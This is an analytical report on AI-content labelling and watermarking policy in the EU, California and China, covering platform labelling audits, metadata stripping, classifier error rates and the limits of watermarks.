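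*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. Persuasion did not differ to a statistically significant degree among the three groups. If the groups were equal, at about 530 people each, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation but could miss a smaller one. Still, the result gives legislatures little reason to expect AI labels to make political messages less persuasive. The experiment used text, which California's marking duty does not cover, and a label on a supposed photograph could matter more because the picture itself is meant to be evidence.

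### What people infer from a missing label

Labelling some content may also make unlabelled content seem authentic, as Senator Becker fears. This worry has some experimental support, though much of it comes from warnings about disputed claims. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which putting warnings on only some items makes the others seem more credible. According to its summary of the research, the effect persists even after participants hear how the labelling policy works.

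AI labels are harder to test because a study needs several combinations of picture and claim. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* criticises an earlier experiment that used only misleading AI-generated images. That experiment could not show how labels affect harmless AI pictures or false posts that use human-made pictures.

*Unspectacular Feed* summarises an experiment that did cover these cases. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, which favours mandates. But participants treated the labels as evidence about the claims themselves, so they also became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

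The effect may well be stronger in a real feed. Jakesch and colleagues, also cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and described them as written by either AI or a person. The AI description reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human writing, and social media feeds contain such a mix.

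A calculation with invented numbers shows when the inference is dangerous. Suppose a feed of 1,000 pictures has 700 real photographs, 280 harmless AI images and 20 deceptive AI images, and labels reach 90% of the harmless AI images.

| Pictures | Share made by AI | Share that are deceptive AI images |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures, before labelling | 30% | 2.0% |
| Unlabelled pictures, if labels reach no deceptive images | 6.4% | 2.7% |
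| Unlabelled pictures, if labels reach half the deceptive images | 5.1% | 1.4% |

In the middle row, viewers are right to think that an unlabelled picture is much less likely to be AI-generated than before. But they would be wrong to become less wary, because the picture is slightly more likely to be a deceptive AI image. Labels have removed harmless AI images from the unlabelled group and left all the deceptive ones.

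Labelling makes unlabelled pictures safer only if it covers a larger share of deceptive images than of pictures in general, which here means more than about 26%. The objection about false reassurance therefore depends largely on the objection about who complies. Both are serious if most deceivers evade labels, but if more than about a quarter are as careless as whoever faked the McConnell photograph, unlabelled pictures become safer. Real photographs with false captions would remain a problem.

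Marking photographs as well as AI output could make unmarked content look fake. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself count against content. Under California's plan to mark both, some viewers may take an unmarked picture for a real photograph and others may take it for a fake.

### Laws aimed at particular harms

A legislature can ban specific abuses instead of requiring all content to be marked. This suits intimate images published without consent especially well, since they do harm whether or not viewers know their origin. The US Take It Down Act makes publishing them a crime, whether they are real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a victim's request, so platforms don't need watermarks or classifiers to find them.

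The EU's July 2026 regulation bans certain AI tools from 2 December, the deadline it also gave older generators to start marking their output. The ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text.

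A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material, such as a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs, or a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it because it lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Since the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal use, the ban appears not to cover a pupil who undresses a classmate's photograph for his friends, and other laws would have to cover that case.

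The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark output. But Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure. A nudification site with annual turnover of €1 million would therefore face at most a €70,000 fine, which its owner might treat as a business expense.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools has begun slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, though the sites' operators had known the date for months. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) adds that 81 members of the European Parliament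 had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

### Less control of distribution, or more?

Harm-based laws affect far fewer pictures than a provenance mandate, but they require more power over each one. California will expect a platform to show where a picture came from and leave it online. The Take It Down Act requires the platform to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This duty to remove makes the platform a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. A mistaken removal also does more harm than a mistaken label, because it takes a lawful picture offline.

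The EU ban formally applies to toolmakers and users, but enforcing it also involves distributors. If a foreign site ignores the ban, a regulator can try to cut it off from app stores, search results, advertising or payments. The European Commission is already asking Apple, Google and Meta to account for their efforts against such tools, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026). This resembles the informal pressure on intermediaries that Tusikov found in the campaign against counterfeit goods.

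Neither law reaches every copy. The Assembly committee cites a 2024 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which the images appeared on social media in more than 60% of school cases. Platforms can remove those copies, but not pictures that pupils show each other on a phone.

Removal on request also works best when a victim can recognise the abuse and report it. A fake video of a collapsing bridge has no obvious victim to request removal, and a false recording of a candidate can do its damage within 48 hours. A removal duty for political fakes would require platforms or officials to decide what is false, which is more intrusive than reading a watermark and raises much harder questions about free speech.

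### The reply from supporters of mandates

Supporters can accept much of this criticism, because they don't have to claim that marks will expose every fake. TransparencyCoalition.ai, an advocacy group that backed SB 1000, told the Assembly committee that disclosures should help people judge the "probable origin" of content. On this view, a mandate succeeds if people know the origin of many more pictures than before, even if determined forgers evade it.

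That is a reasonable aim, and it addresses the complaint that some people will evade the rules, but it doesn't fully address the evidence on how viewers react. If people mistake origin for truth, greater coverage will make them more suspicious of honest AI images and could make them less careful about everything else. California dropped its optional visible label partly for this reason, but the notices on its large platforms could cause the same problem.

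Supporters have a better argument for combining the two approaches, as the EU does. Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times. When people abuse a mainstream tool, investigators can use a durable mark to identify which system made an image, and so whose safeguards failed. The mark is much less likely to help with a nudification site that already ignores the ban, which has little reason to obey a marking rule either.

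## Do marks reach viewers when platforms have no duty to keep them?

Europe's marking duty and the voluntary C2PA standard both let platforms decide whether to show viewers what a mark records. Journalists and researchers have tested platforms by uploading marked AI files and checking for a label. In October 2025, platforms showed viewers very little. By September 2026, they labelled most files that arrived with their marks intact, but they still deleted most of the metadata, and most of the deepfakes researchers found in circulation had no label.

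### Tests with marked files

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials. They posted it with default settings on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, calling the clip "altered or synthetic" in a description they had to click to open. The notice did not mention AI.

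A single video cannot show how often platforms label AI content. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger audit that autumn, with 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

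Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform, and the device used to upload it.

On 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking duty began for new systems, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten AI tools to make eight videos and nine images of a person walking down a street (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They uploaded all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and also uploaded the videos to YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

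| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The two tests used different files, and in September one more label would have raised a platform's rate by at least six points, so the smaller increases mean little. Instagram's increase is too large to be chance, though the different files may explain part of it.

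Two of the September files, from the video company Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. Excluding these two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. In the coverage formula, this rate estimates r, the share of surviving marks that platforms read and show, because the researchers uploaded original files with intact marks.

### Reading, keeping and showing

A platform can read a mark when a file arrives, delete it, and still show a label, or it can read the mark and show nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

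Incompatible formats caused many of the failures to read marks in March. IPTC explains that Meta's AI tool wrote its notice into ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs inside Content Credentials. Instagram seemed to check only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the Content Credentials. Pinterest checked both, but its software could read OpenAI's records and not Google's more complex ones. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the notice in both places, an improvement that would take little work.

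The format of a file's marks still seemed to affect labelling in September. Google's Gemini put metadata, Content Credentials, a SynthID watermark and a visible watermark on its files, and platforms labelled all seven uploads. Kling, a video and image generator, used metadata without Content Credentials, plus a visible watermark, and platforms labelled one upload in seven. But Content Credentials did not guarantee a label. TikTok says in its policy that it reads them, yet it did not label either of the two files from OpenAI.

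Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts wherever the platforms allowed it, to see which marks remained. Most of the original marks were gone. The only ones left were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. This result supports the EU Code's decision to require a watermark as well as metadata.

Losing metadata matters most when someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere. The first platform may have labelled the video correctly, but the next one receives a file without its metadata and can identify it as AI-generated only by a watermark or a classifier. TikTok largely avoids this problem by writing its own AI notice into the files that users download, much as China requires platforms to do. YouTube did so for some files.

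Some watermarks also fail to survive ordinary handling. According to GDN Online, Reuters tested Meta's new checking tool in July 2026 on 40 images from Meta's generator. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Google reports far better survival for SynthID, so s, the share of marks that survive, depends heavily on which watermark a company chooses.

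A label also has to appear where people will see it. In a wider collection of 10,722 public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok and X displayed every AI label directly. YouTube displayed 82% of its labels directly and Instagram 60%, and both put the rest in post descriptions. The upload tests count labels in descriptions as successes, so they overstate what someone scrolling through a feed would notice.

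### Posts already in circulation

Upload tests use fresh files from people who want the marks to work, while audits of public posts include files that people have cropped, recorded from a screen or made with tools that don't add marks. The audits measure coverage more directly, but they usually can't show whether the toolmaker, the uploader or the platform was responsible for a missing label.

The research group AI Forensics published two such audits. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain in June 2025. About half of the AI posts on TikTok had a label or a disclosure in the caption, and three of the 13 AI posts on Instagram had a label. Uploaders had added all but one of the labels on TikTok themselves.

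The second audit, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content. The accounts posted 43,798 items between 13 August and 13 September 2025, and 55% had no disclosure. TikTok had put its own label on only 1.38%. The company has separately reported 1.3 billion labelled AI posts, but coverage can't be calculated without a count of the unlabelled ones.

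Misleading posts were labeled less often. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation had a visible label. Its fact-checkers worked from a sample of October 2025 posts on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. According to the group's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), the sample gave more weight to posts with more views, so the figure reflects what people were likely to see.

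The most recent figures come from posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected at the end of August 2026. They annotated 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and identified 43 deepfakes. Fourteen of these (33%) had a platform label, counting any labels that uploaders had switched on. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The annotators counted only posts with clear signs of AI generation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

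Platforms seem to be adding more of the labels themselves. Uploaders added almost all of TikTok's labels in the June 2025 audit, but 37% in the 2026 collection.

The coverage formula gives a rough idea of what happened to the other deepfakes. If platforms show a label for 65% of the marks that reach them, and 33% of deepfakes have a label, then

g × s ≤ 0.33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.5

So at most about half of these deepfakes reached the platform with a readable mark. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 14 labels must have come from uploaders or classifiers. The estimate combines two small samples, and some posts were made before platforms began automatic labelling, so it could easily be far off. Still, it suggests that even if platforms had read every mark, half or more of these deepfakes would have gone unlabelled.

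### Content Credentials on news sites

IPTC's crawler visits news sites each month, takes the main picture from up to 20 recent articles on each, and checks the file for metadata. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, had Content Credentials in July 2026. IPTC's *Metawatch* reports that by November the share had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 publishers.

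These percentages don't measure how often marks survive, because most news photographs come from cameras that never signed them. IPTC's *About Metawatch* also says that the crawler can rarely tell a stripped record from one that never existed. However, ordinary metadata such as captions and credits is much older and more common in professional photography than signed marks, and only 9.9% of the November images had any that IPTC tracks. Stripping is therefore probably widespread on news sites as well as social networks. Across four crawler runs in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and 18 went from some to none.

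OpenAI had signed six of the 15 July images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, so a missing record on these sites is still almost no evidence that a picture is fake.

### Why files lose their marks

Much of the metadata loss is a side effect of saving bandwidth. A platform makes smaller copies of each upload for different screens, and the software often doesn't copy the metadata. News sites have the same problem with content delivery networks, the services that store and resize their pictures. IPTC accepts that publishers may want to strip metadata from small images to save bandwidth, but encourages them to keep it on large ones.

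Compression also breaks a Content Credential's hash, as it probably did for one of the 15 images in IPTC's July sample. A platform that wanted to keep the history valid would have to sign a new record. That requires certificates and software, plus extra processing for every upload, which is a significant expense at the scale of Instagram or YouTube.

Privacy is another reason to delete metadata, which can reveal where and when a photograph was taken. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, cites earlier work on Facebook's removal of metadata for privacy. Privacy doesn't justify deleting a notice that an image came from an AI generator, though, because a platform could remove the location and keep the notice.

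TikTok already adds notices to downloads, so the technical obstacles are not decisive for a large company. The lack of commercial reward may matter more. A platform earns money when people watch and share posts, and two 2026 studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that engagement can fall when posts have an AI label. Stanusch and colleagues, however, found no significant difference on TikTok. But even if labels don't reduce engagement, a platform gains little by telling users that a popular video is synthetic. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

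### Promises and performance

Platforms' promises to label AI video made no visible difference in October 2025. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label it, according to The Washington Post, but neither labelled the Sora clip. Snapchat, which seemed to have no ties to the standard, didn't label it either. Meta and Pinterest also left the clip unlabelled, but they broke no specific commitment because they had promised to label images, not video.

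By September 2026 the platforms that had made promises were doing better. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, lists nine platforms that say they look for marks added when a tool creates content. Three of them, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, labelled 29 of 42 uploads (69%) in the September test. X, which is not on the list and has not disclosed how it detects AI content, labelled 41%. This comparison is weak evidence that promises cause labelling, because it includes only one platform that is not on the list and because companies that already intend to label content are more likely to promise it.

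David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that its March results confirmed that such voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That was a fair reading of Instagram's 14%, but the September results show it is too harsh. By September, the EU's marking duty had started and California's platform rules were about three months away, so the tests can't show how much platforms would have improved without that pressure.

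Platforms have announced further changes since August. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 11 November that X was testing a new automated way to detect and tag AI posts. Meta went further on 2 December by putting more responsibility on the people who post (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Instagram and Facebook now require a label on realistic AI images, video and audio. Instagram's earlier rule for uploaders did not cover images. If Meta detects an undisclosed item, it limits the item's reach until the uploader adds a label or successfully requests a review. It will also stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. By contrast, the automatic labels YouTube introduced in May do not affect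 a video's ranking or its ability to earn money, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. This gives honest creators less reason to hide their use of AI.

Meta's rule started on the day the EU's marking duty began to apply to older generators, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the law caused it. The rule is too recent to have affected any of these audits. If Meta enforces it, a private company will be restricting the circulation of unlabelled posts more than either the EU or California requires.

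### What California's results could show

California's duties on large platforms begin on 1 January 2027, after which researchers can compare labelling with and without a legal duty. The most useful test would be to upload the same marked files before and after that date, in California and somewhere without such a duty, such as the EU. If labelling rose only in California, the duty would be the likely cause. If it rose in both places, platforms might have extended California's rules to all their users, or might have continued the improvement that began in 2026.

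Researchers should also download the files and check what metadata remains, because the law restricts stripping as well as requiring disclosure. This may be more informative than measuring labelling, which had already reached 61% in the September test. Most metadata was still disappearing, so even partial compliance with the rule on stripping should be easy to see.

If platforms still labelled about 60% of marked files at the end of 2027 and the Attorney General had brought no cases, the result would be better evidence of weak enforcement than of a flaw in the duty itself. If platforms had paid penalties and still not improved, the case for heavier control of distribution would be much stronger. Researchers would also have to exclude marks that don't follow a widely adopted standard, because platforms may lawfully ignore them.

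## Can control of distribution catch content that arrives unmarked?

In the September test, platforms labelled about two-thirds of the files that arrived with a machine-readable mark, but half or more of the deepfakes in circulation may have had no such mark. California's platform rules can't help with unmarked deepfakes. China requires platforms to look for them, and its enforcement record is the best available evidence of whether that works.

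### Where unmarked content comes from

Many image generators do not mark their output. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig made at least two images with each of 50 popular services and searched the files, the documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks. They found marks at 19 services (38%), five of which marked only some images.

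| Type of service | Services that marked at least some images |
|---|---|
| Companies running their own models | 8 of 10 |
| Services connected to another company's model | 6 of 15 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site | 2 of 10 |
| Services offering someone else's model under their own brand | 3 of 15 |

The 38% is a share of services, not images. ChatGPT and Gemini marked their output and presumably make far more images than most small apps, so the share of images with a mark was probably much higher. The count also predates the EU's marking duty and OpenAI's adoption of SynthID. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since.

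Many of the marks were weak. Six of the 19 services used only ordinary metadata, and eight used an invisible watermark. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a paper comparing policy debates with what the technology can do, lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues also detected them in Stability AI and several small services, but both papers found that few companies used them. Providers had a commercial reason not to watermark. *AI Watermarking* cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

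Open-weight models are harder to deal with because users can generate content that never carries a mark. Stability AI watermarked images made on its own website, but when Rijsbosch and colleagues ran three versions of its Stable Diffusion model through Hugging Face's built-in tool, they found no mark. Most services add the mark with separate code, which anyone running the model themselves can leave out.

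A developer can instead train the model itself to produce watermarked pictures, so a user would have to alter the model to get unmarked ones. This would stop many casual users but not skilled ones. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker with full access to the model.

### What the impossibility result proves

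Even a user who never sees the inside of the model can remove a watermark, under certain assumptions. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguished strong watermarks from weak ones. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without noticeably damaging the content. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes, such as compression or light cropping. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible if two conditions hold:

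- The attacker can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good response to the same request.

Under these conditions, an efficient attacker can almost always turn a watermarked item into an unmarked one of at least equal quality. The attacker can do this without the secret key and without knowing which watermark the provider used.

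The proof relies on the detector having a low false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flags only one unmarked picture in a thousand, it can flag only a tiny fraction of all the good pictures that could answer a request. Someone who can move freely from one good picture to another will therefore almost certainly end up with one the detector doesn't flag.

"As good" here means that the output answers the request just as well, which is a weaker condition than being the same picture. A forger who wants a convincing picture of a flood won't mind if the trees have moved. The theorem's guarantee is weaker for someone who has to keep one exact picture, because they can change less.

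Zhang and colleagues removed all five watermarks they tried, three for text and two for images, with only minor loss of quality. They also argued that both conditions would become easier to meet as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since 2023. They accepted that weak watermarks are still useful, because they make deception harder and can trace an exact copy. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that the image version of SynthID survives more than 99% of common edits, which is an excellent result for a weak watermark and consistent with the theorem.

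A weak watermark can survive most of the changes on the EU Code's test list. California's demand for a mark that is extremely hard to remove is closer to strong watermarking, so providers will have to rely heavily on its exception for what isn't technically feasible. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes a more practical test. Before release, a provider would fix its detector, the kinds of content it covers, the changes the watermark should survive and the passing score, and would then certify how the watermark performed. That would supply the figures the EU Code leaves out. However, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out, Article 50 requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit.

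A false provenance record can be worse than a missing one, because a platform that reads only the record would pass the false assurance on to viewers. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) tested the public Content Credentials checking tool on the same watermarked AI image with different records attached. The tool identified the image as AI-generated when the record was accurate, but when the record was misleading, it presented the image as edited by a person and did not mention AI, even though the watermark was still there. A platform would notice the contradiction if it compared the record with the watermark.

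### Looking for AI content without a mark

When a file has no mark and the uploader declares nothing, a platform has to rely on classifiers and human reviewers. A classifier's usefulness depends heavily on how rare unmarked AI content is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, 100 of every 1,000 posts are AI-made. As in the earlier case where platforms kept 90% of marks, 63 of the 100 arrive with a mark and 37 without one. The platform runs a classifier on all unmarked posts. The classifier catches 60% of the 37 AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 human posts.

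| Unmarked posts | AI-made | Human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 |

If the platform shows every surviving mark, the classifier raises coverage from 63% to 85%. But two-thirds of its flags are wrong. In general,

Share of flags that are correct = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the AI-made share of the posts checked (37 of 937, about 4%), d is the share of those AI posts the classifier catches, and f is the share of human posts it wrongly flags. Reducing f to 1% would make 71% of the flags correct, but reducing false alarms usually means missing more AI posts.

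As marking improves, a smaller share of the classifier's flags are correct, because fewer AI posts arrive unmarked while it wrongly flags just as many human posts. If only 10 AI posts arrived unmarked, the classifier would catch six of them and still flag 45 human posts, so only 12% of its flags would be correct. A classifier's confidence score for a particular post is also an unreliable guide to whether AI made it. *Watermarking* says that a detection report must never present a raw score as the probability that AI made something.

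The 60% detection rate is an average, so the rate could also be much lower for the posts that matter most. Suppose careless people made 27 of the 37 unmarked AI posts and determined forgers made ten. A classifier that caught 75% of the careless posts and 20% of the forgeries would still catch 22 in all, but it would miss eight of the ten forgeries.

Real classifiers do not perform much better than this in difficult conditions. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real photographs that AI had partly altered. Detectors trained on one generator's images can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a newer generator, and more on compressed files.

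With so many uploads, even a small error rate produces a large number of mistakes. Chinese internet users upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to OCPL. If 90% were human-made and a detector wrongly flagged 5% of those as AI-generated, it would make about 5.9 million false flags a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take around 12,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The largest platforms together could perhaps afford that, but human reviewers often can't tell whether a video is AI-generated either.

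### China's record since September 2025

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) that in the first four months of the labelling rules, the major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items and the leading social platforms put prominent notices on more than 220 million. People never post most of what a chatbot writes for them, so the gap between these totals doesn't mean that nearly all the labels disappeared. The platforms' total is large, at about 1.8 million notices a day. But Xinhua does not separate notices based on metadata or declarations from those based on detection, so the total can't show how well platforms find content that arrives unmarked.

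Regulators began a series of public campaigns in February 2026. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Yonnex Li, 2026) calls the February operation the first major enforcement action the authorities had disclosed since the labelling duty began. TechNode (2026) lists fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents among the violations.

In April the CAC acted against toolmakers, which Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) identifies as three ByteDance services, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI. At the end of the month, it launched a wider campaign. According to gov.cn, the targets ranged from disinformation to low-grade AI material that officials call "digital swill". Hong Kong China News Agency's *China's Internet Regulator Tackles AI Application Abuses* (2026) gives totals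 for both phases. National Business Daily's *Regulators Crack Down on AI Impersonation of Public Figures* (2026) reports a narrower operation in November.

| Announced in 2026 | Target | Reported action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 items removed, 13,421 accounts penalised | TechNode |
| April | Three ByteDance services that did not label properly | Warnings, orders to correct, penalties for responsible staff | Reuters |
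| July | AI misuse of all kinds, first phase | Over 6 million items, 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products | Hong Kong China News Agency |
| July | Short videos with missing or wrong labels, AI or not | 241,000 videos removed, 21,000 accounts penalised, 1.275 million labels corrected or added | Xinhuanet |
| September | AI misuse of all kinds, second phase | 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts, 2,400 sites and apps | Hong Kong China News Agency |
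| November | AI impersonation of public figures | 47,000 items, 3,961 accounts | National Business Daily |

Most of these numbers are only partly about labels. The two largest removal totals include violent and vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children, which would have been illegal even if correctly labelled. The July figures for short videos relate more closely to labelling, but the offenders that Xinhuanet named had staged scenes with actors, such as a single father delivering takeaway meals with his child, and had not declared them as fiction. Another large figure, 98,000 accounts penalised by early May, has even less to do with AI. Li Hongyang (2026), in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*, explains that regulators acted mainly against accounts that published news without citing sources, and that missing AI labels were one violation among several.

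In the nearly two months covered by the July 2026 figures, platforms removed about one short video for every 32,000 uploaded, and corrected or added about one label for every 6,000. These figures make a fairer comparison than the one in OCPL. OCPL compares daily uploads with a campaign that removed 960,000 items in two months, and concludes that the campaign dealt with only a small part of the problem. But that total matches the one in Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), which covers a campaign that ran before the labelling duty existed.

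These figures are not detection rates, since most uploads aren't AI-made and need no label. Calculating a detection rate would require a count of the unlabelled AI videos that platforms missed, and the regulator has published no such count. According to the figures, platforms fix labels about five times as often as they remove videos, so much of the enforcement is milder than the removal totals suggest.

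Independent checks found AI content that platforms had missed. In February 2026, after the first big campaign, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a social network, according to OCPL. In early June, Zilan Qian, who wrote OCPL, still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. Neither search produced a count, so we can't say whether Chinese platforms do better or worse than TikTok or Instagram.

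Both searches also predate the strictest rule. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) reports that in May the CAC ordered platforms to make uploaders choose a label before publishing a short video. The largest short-video platforms began refusing videos without proper labels in mid-June. An uploader who wants to hide the use of AI must now make a false statement instead of just leaving off the label. Platforms must also recheck older videos in batches, according to China Daily's Chinese-language site. Even so, in July the CAC told local regulators to summon some small and medium-sized platforms that were not applying the rule strictly, which suggests that the state has less control over smaller platforms.

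How well a platform catches unmarked content also depends on its commercial interests. Rednote announced in February that it would label undeclared AI posts itself and restrict their distribution, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). Between January and April it dealt with nearly 150,000 fake AI-generated posts. OCPL attributes this effort largely to Rednote's business, which depends on users believing that they are talking to real people. A platform that earns money from traffic alone has a reason to tolerate more synthetic content, and it has no minimum detection rate to meet.

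### People wrongly flagged, and people who sell clean output

China's platforms also flag people who didn't use AI. Writers on Rednote and Weibo complain that platforms have labelled posts they wrote themselves, often because the posts followed a popular template. Digital artists have had so many drawings marked "may contain AI" that some now livestream themselves at work to prove they don't use it. OCPL gives no error rate, so it isn't clear how common these mistakes are. Even a tentative label can hurt an artist whose customers are paying for human work, and a platform does more damage if it also limits the flagged post's reach.

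OCPL argues that the two kinds of error reinforce each other. People who are tired of false flags learn to avoid detection, their techniques spread, and detection gets worse for everyone.

Output without a visible watermark is also sold, some of it legally. Jimeng AI, one of the three services that the CAC punished in April, puts a visible watermark on free users' content but not on paying subscribers'. Chinese law allows this if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the metadata stays in the file. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, leaves the visible watermark off by default. It doesn't have to follow Chinese rules, but people in China can reach it through a VPN.

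Removing AI labels is illegal in China, but Xinhua's reporters searched shopping and social media sites early in 2026 and found tools for doing it from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), along with bespoke services costing thousands. The sellers advertised openly on the large commercial sites that Chinese regulators control most tightly. If regulators can't clear these advertisements from a shopping site, they will find it much harder to recognise every video whose label has been removed. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre, told Xinhua that a file one platform would label can pass unlabelled on another, because platforms differ in their standards and their ability to detect AI.

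### Would pressure on model-hosting sites do more?

Rijsbosch and colleagues would rather act earlier in the chain, on the models themselves. Almost all the services that named an outside model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, or a modified version of one. If a few popular models had durable watermarks built in, many small services would therefore have them by default, and their owners would have to remove them deliberately. The researchers also suggest that hosting sites such as Hugging Face could require these watermarks.

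Building watermarks into models could greatly increase the share of services that mark their output. In the sample of 50 services, 40 did not run on their own models, and 29 of those 40 left every image unmarked. If half of the 29 had passed on a watermark built into the model, about two-thirds of the 50 services would have marked their output, up from 38%.

We can apply the same assumption to the 1,000 posts. Of the 37 AI posts that arrived unmarked, 30 never had a mark and seven lost it on the way. If pressure on developers and hosting sites gave half of the 30 a mark, and 90% of those marks survived, 13 or 14 more posts would arrive marked. The classifier caught more, 22, but it also flagged 45 human posts. Marking inside the model flags no human posts, because cameras don't run models like Stable Diffusion. It also requires much less control over what people post, since the state has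 to supervise a few hosting sites and developers instead of every upload.

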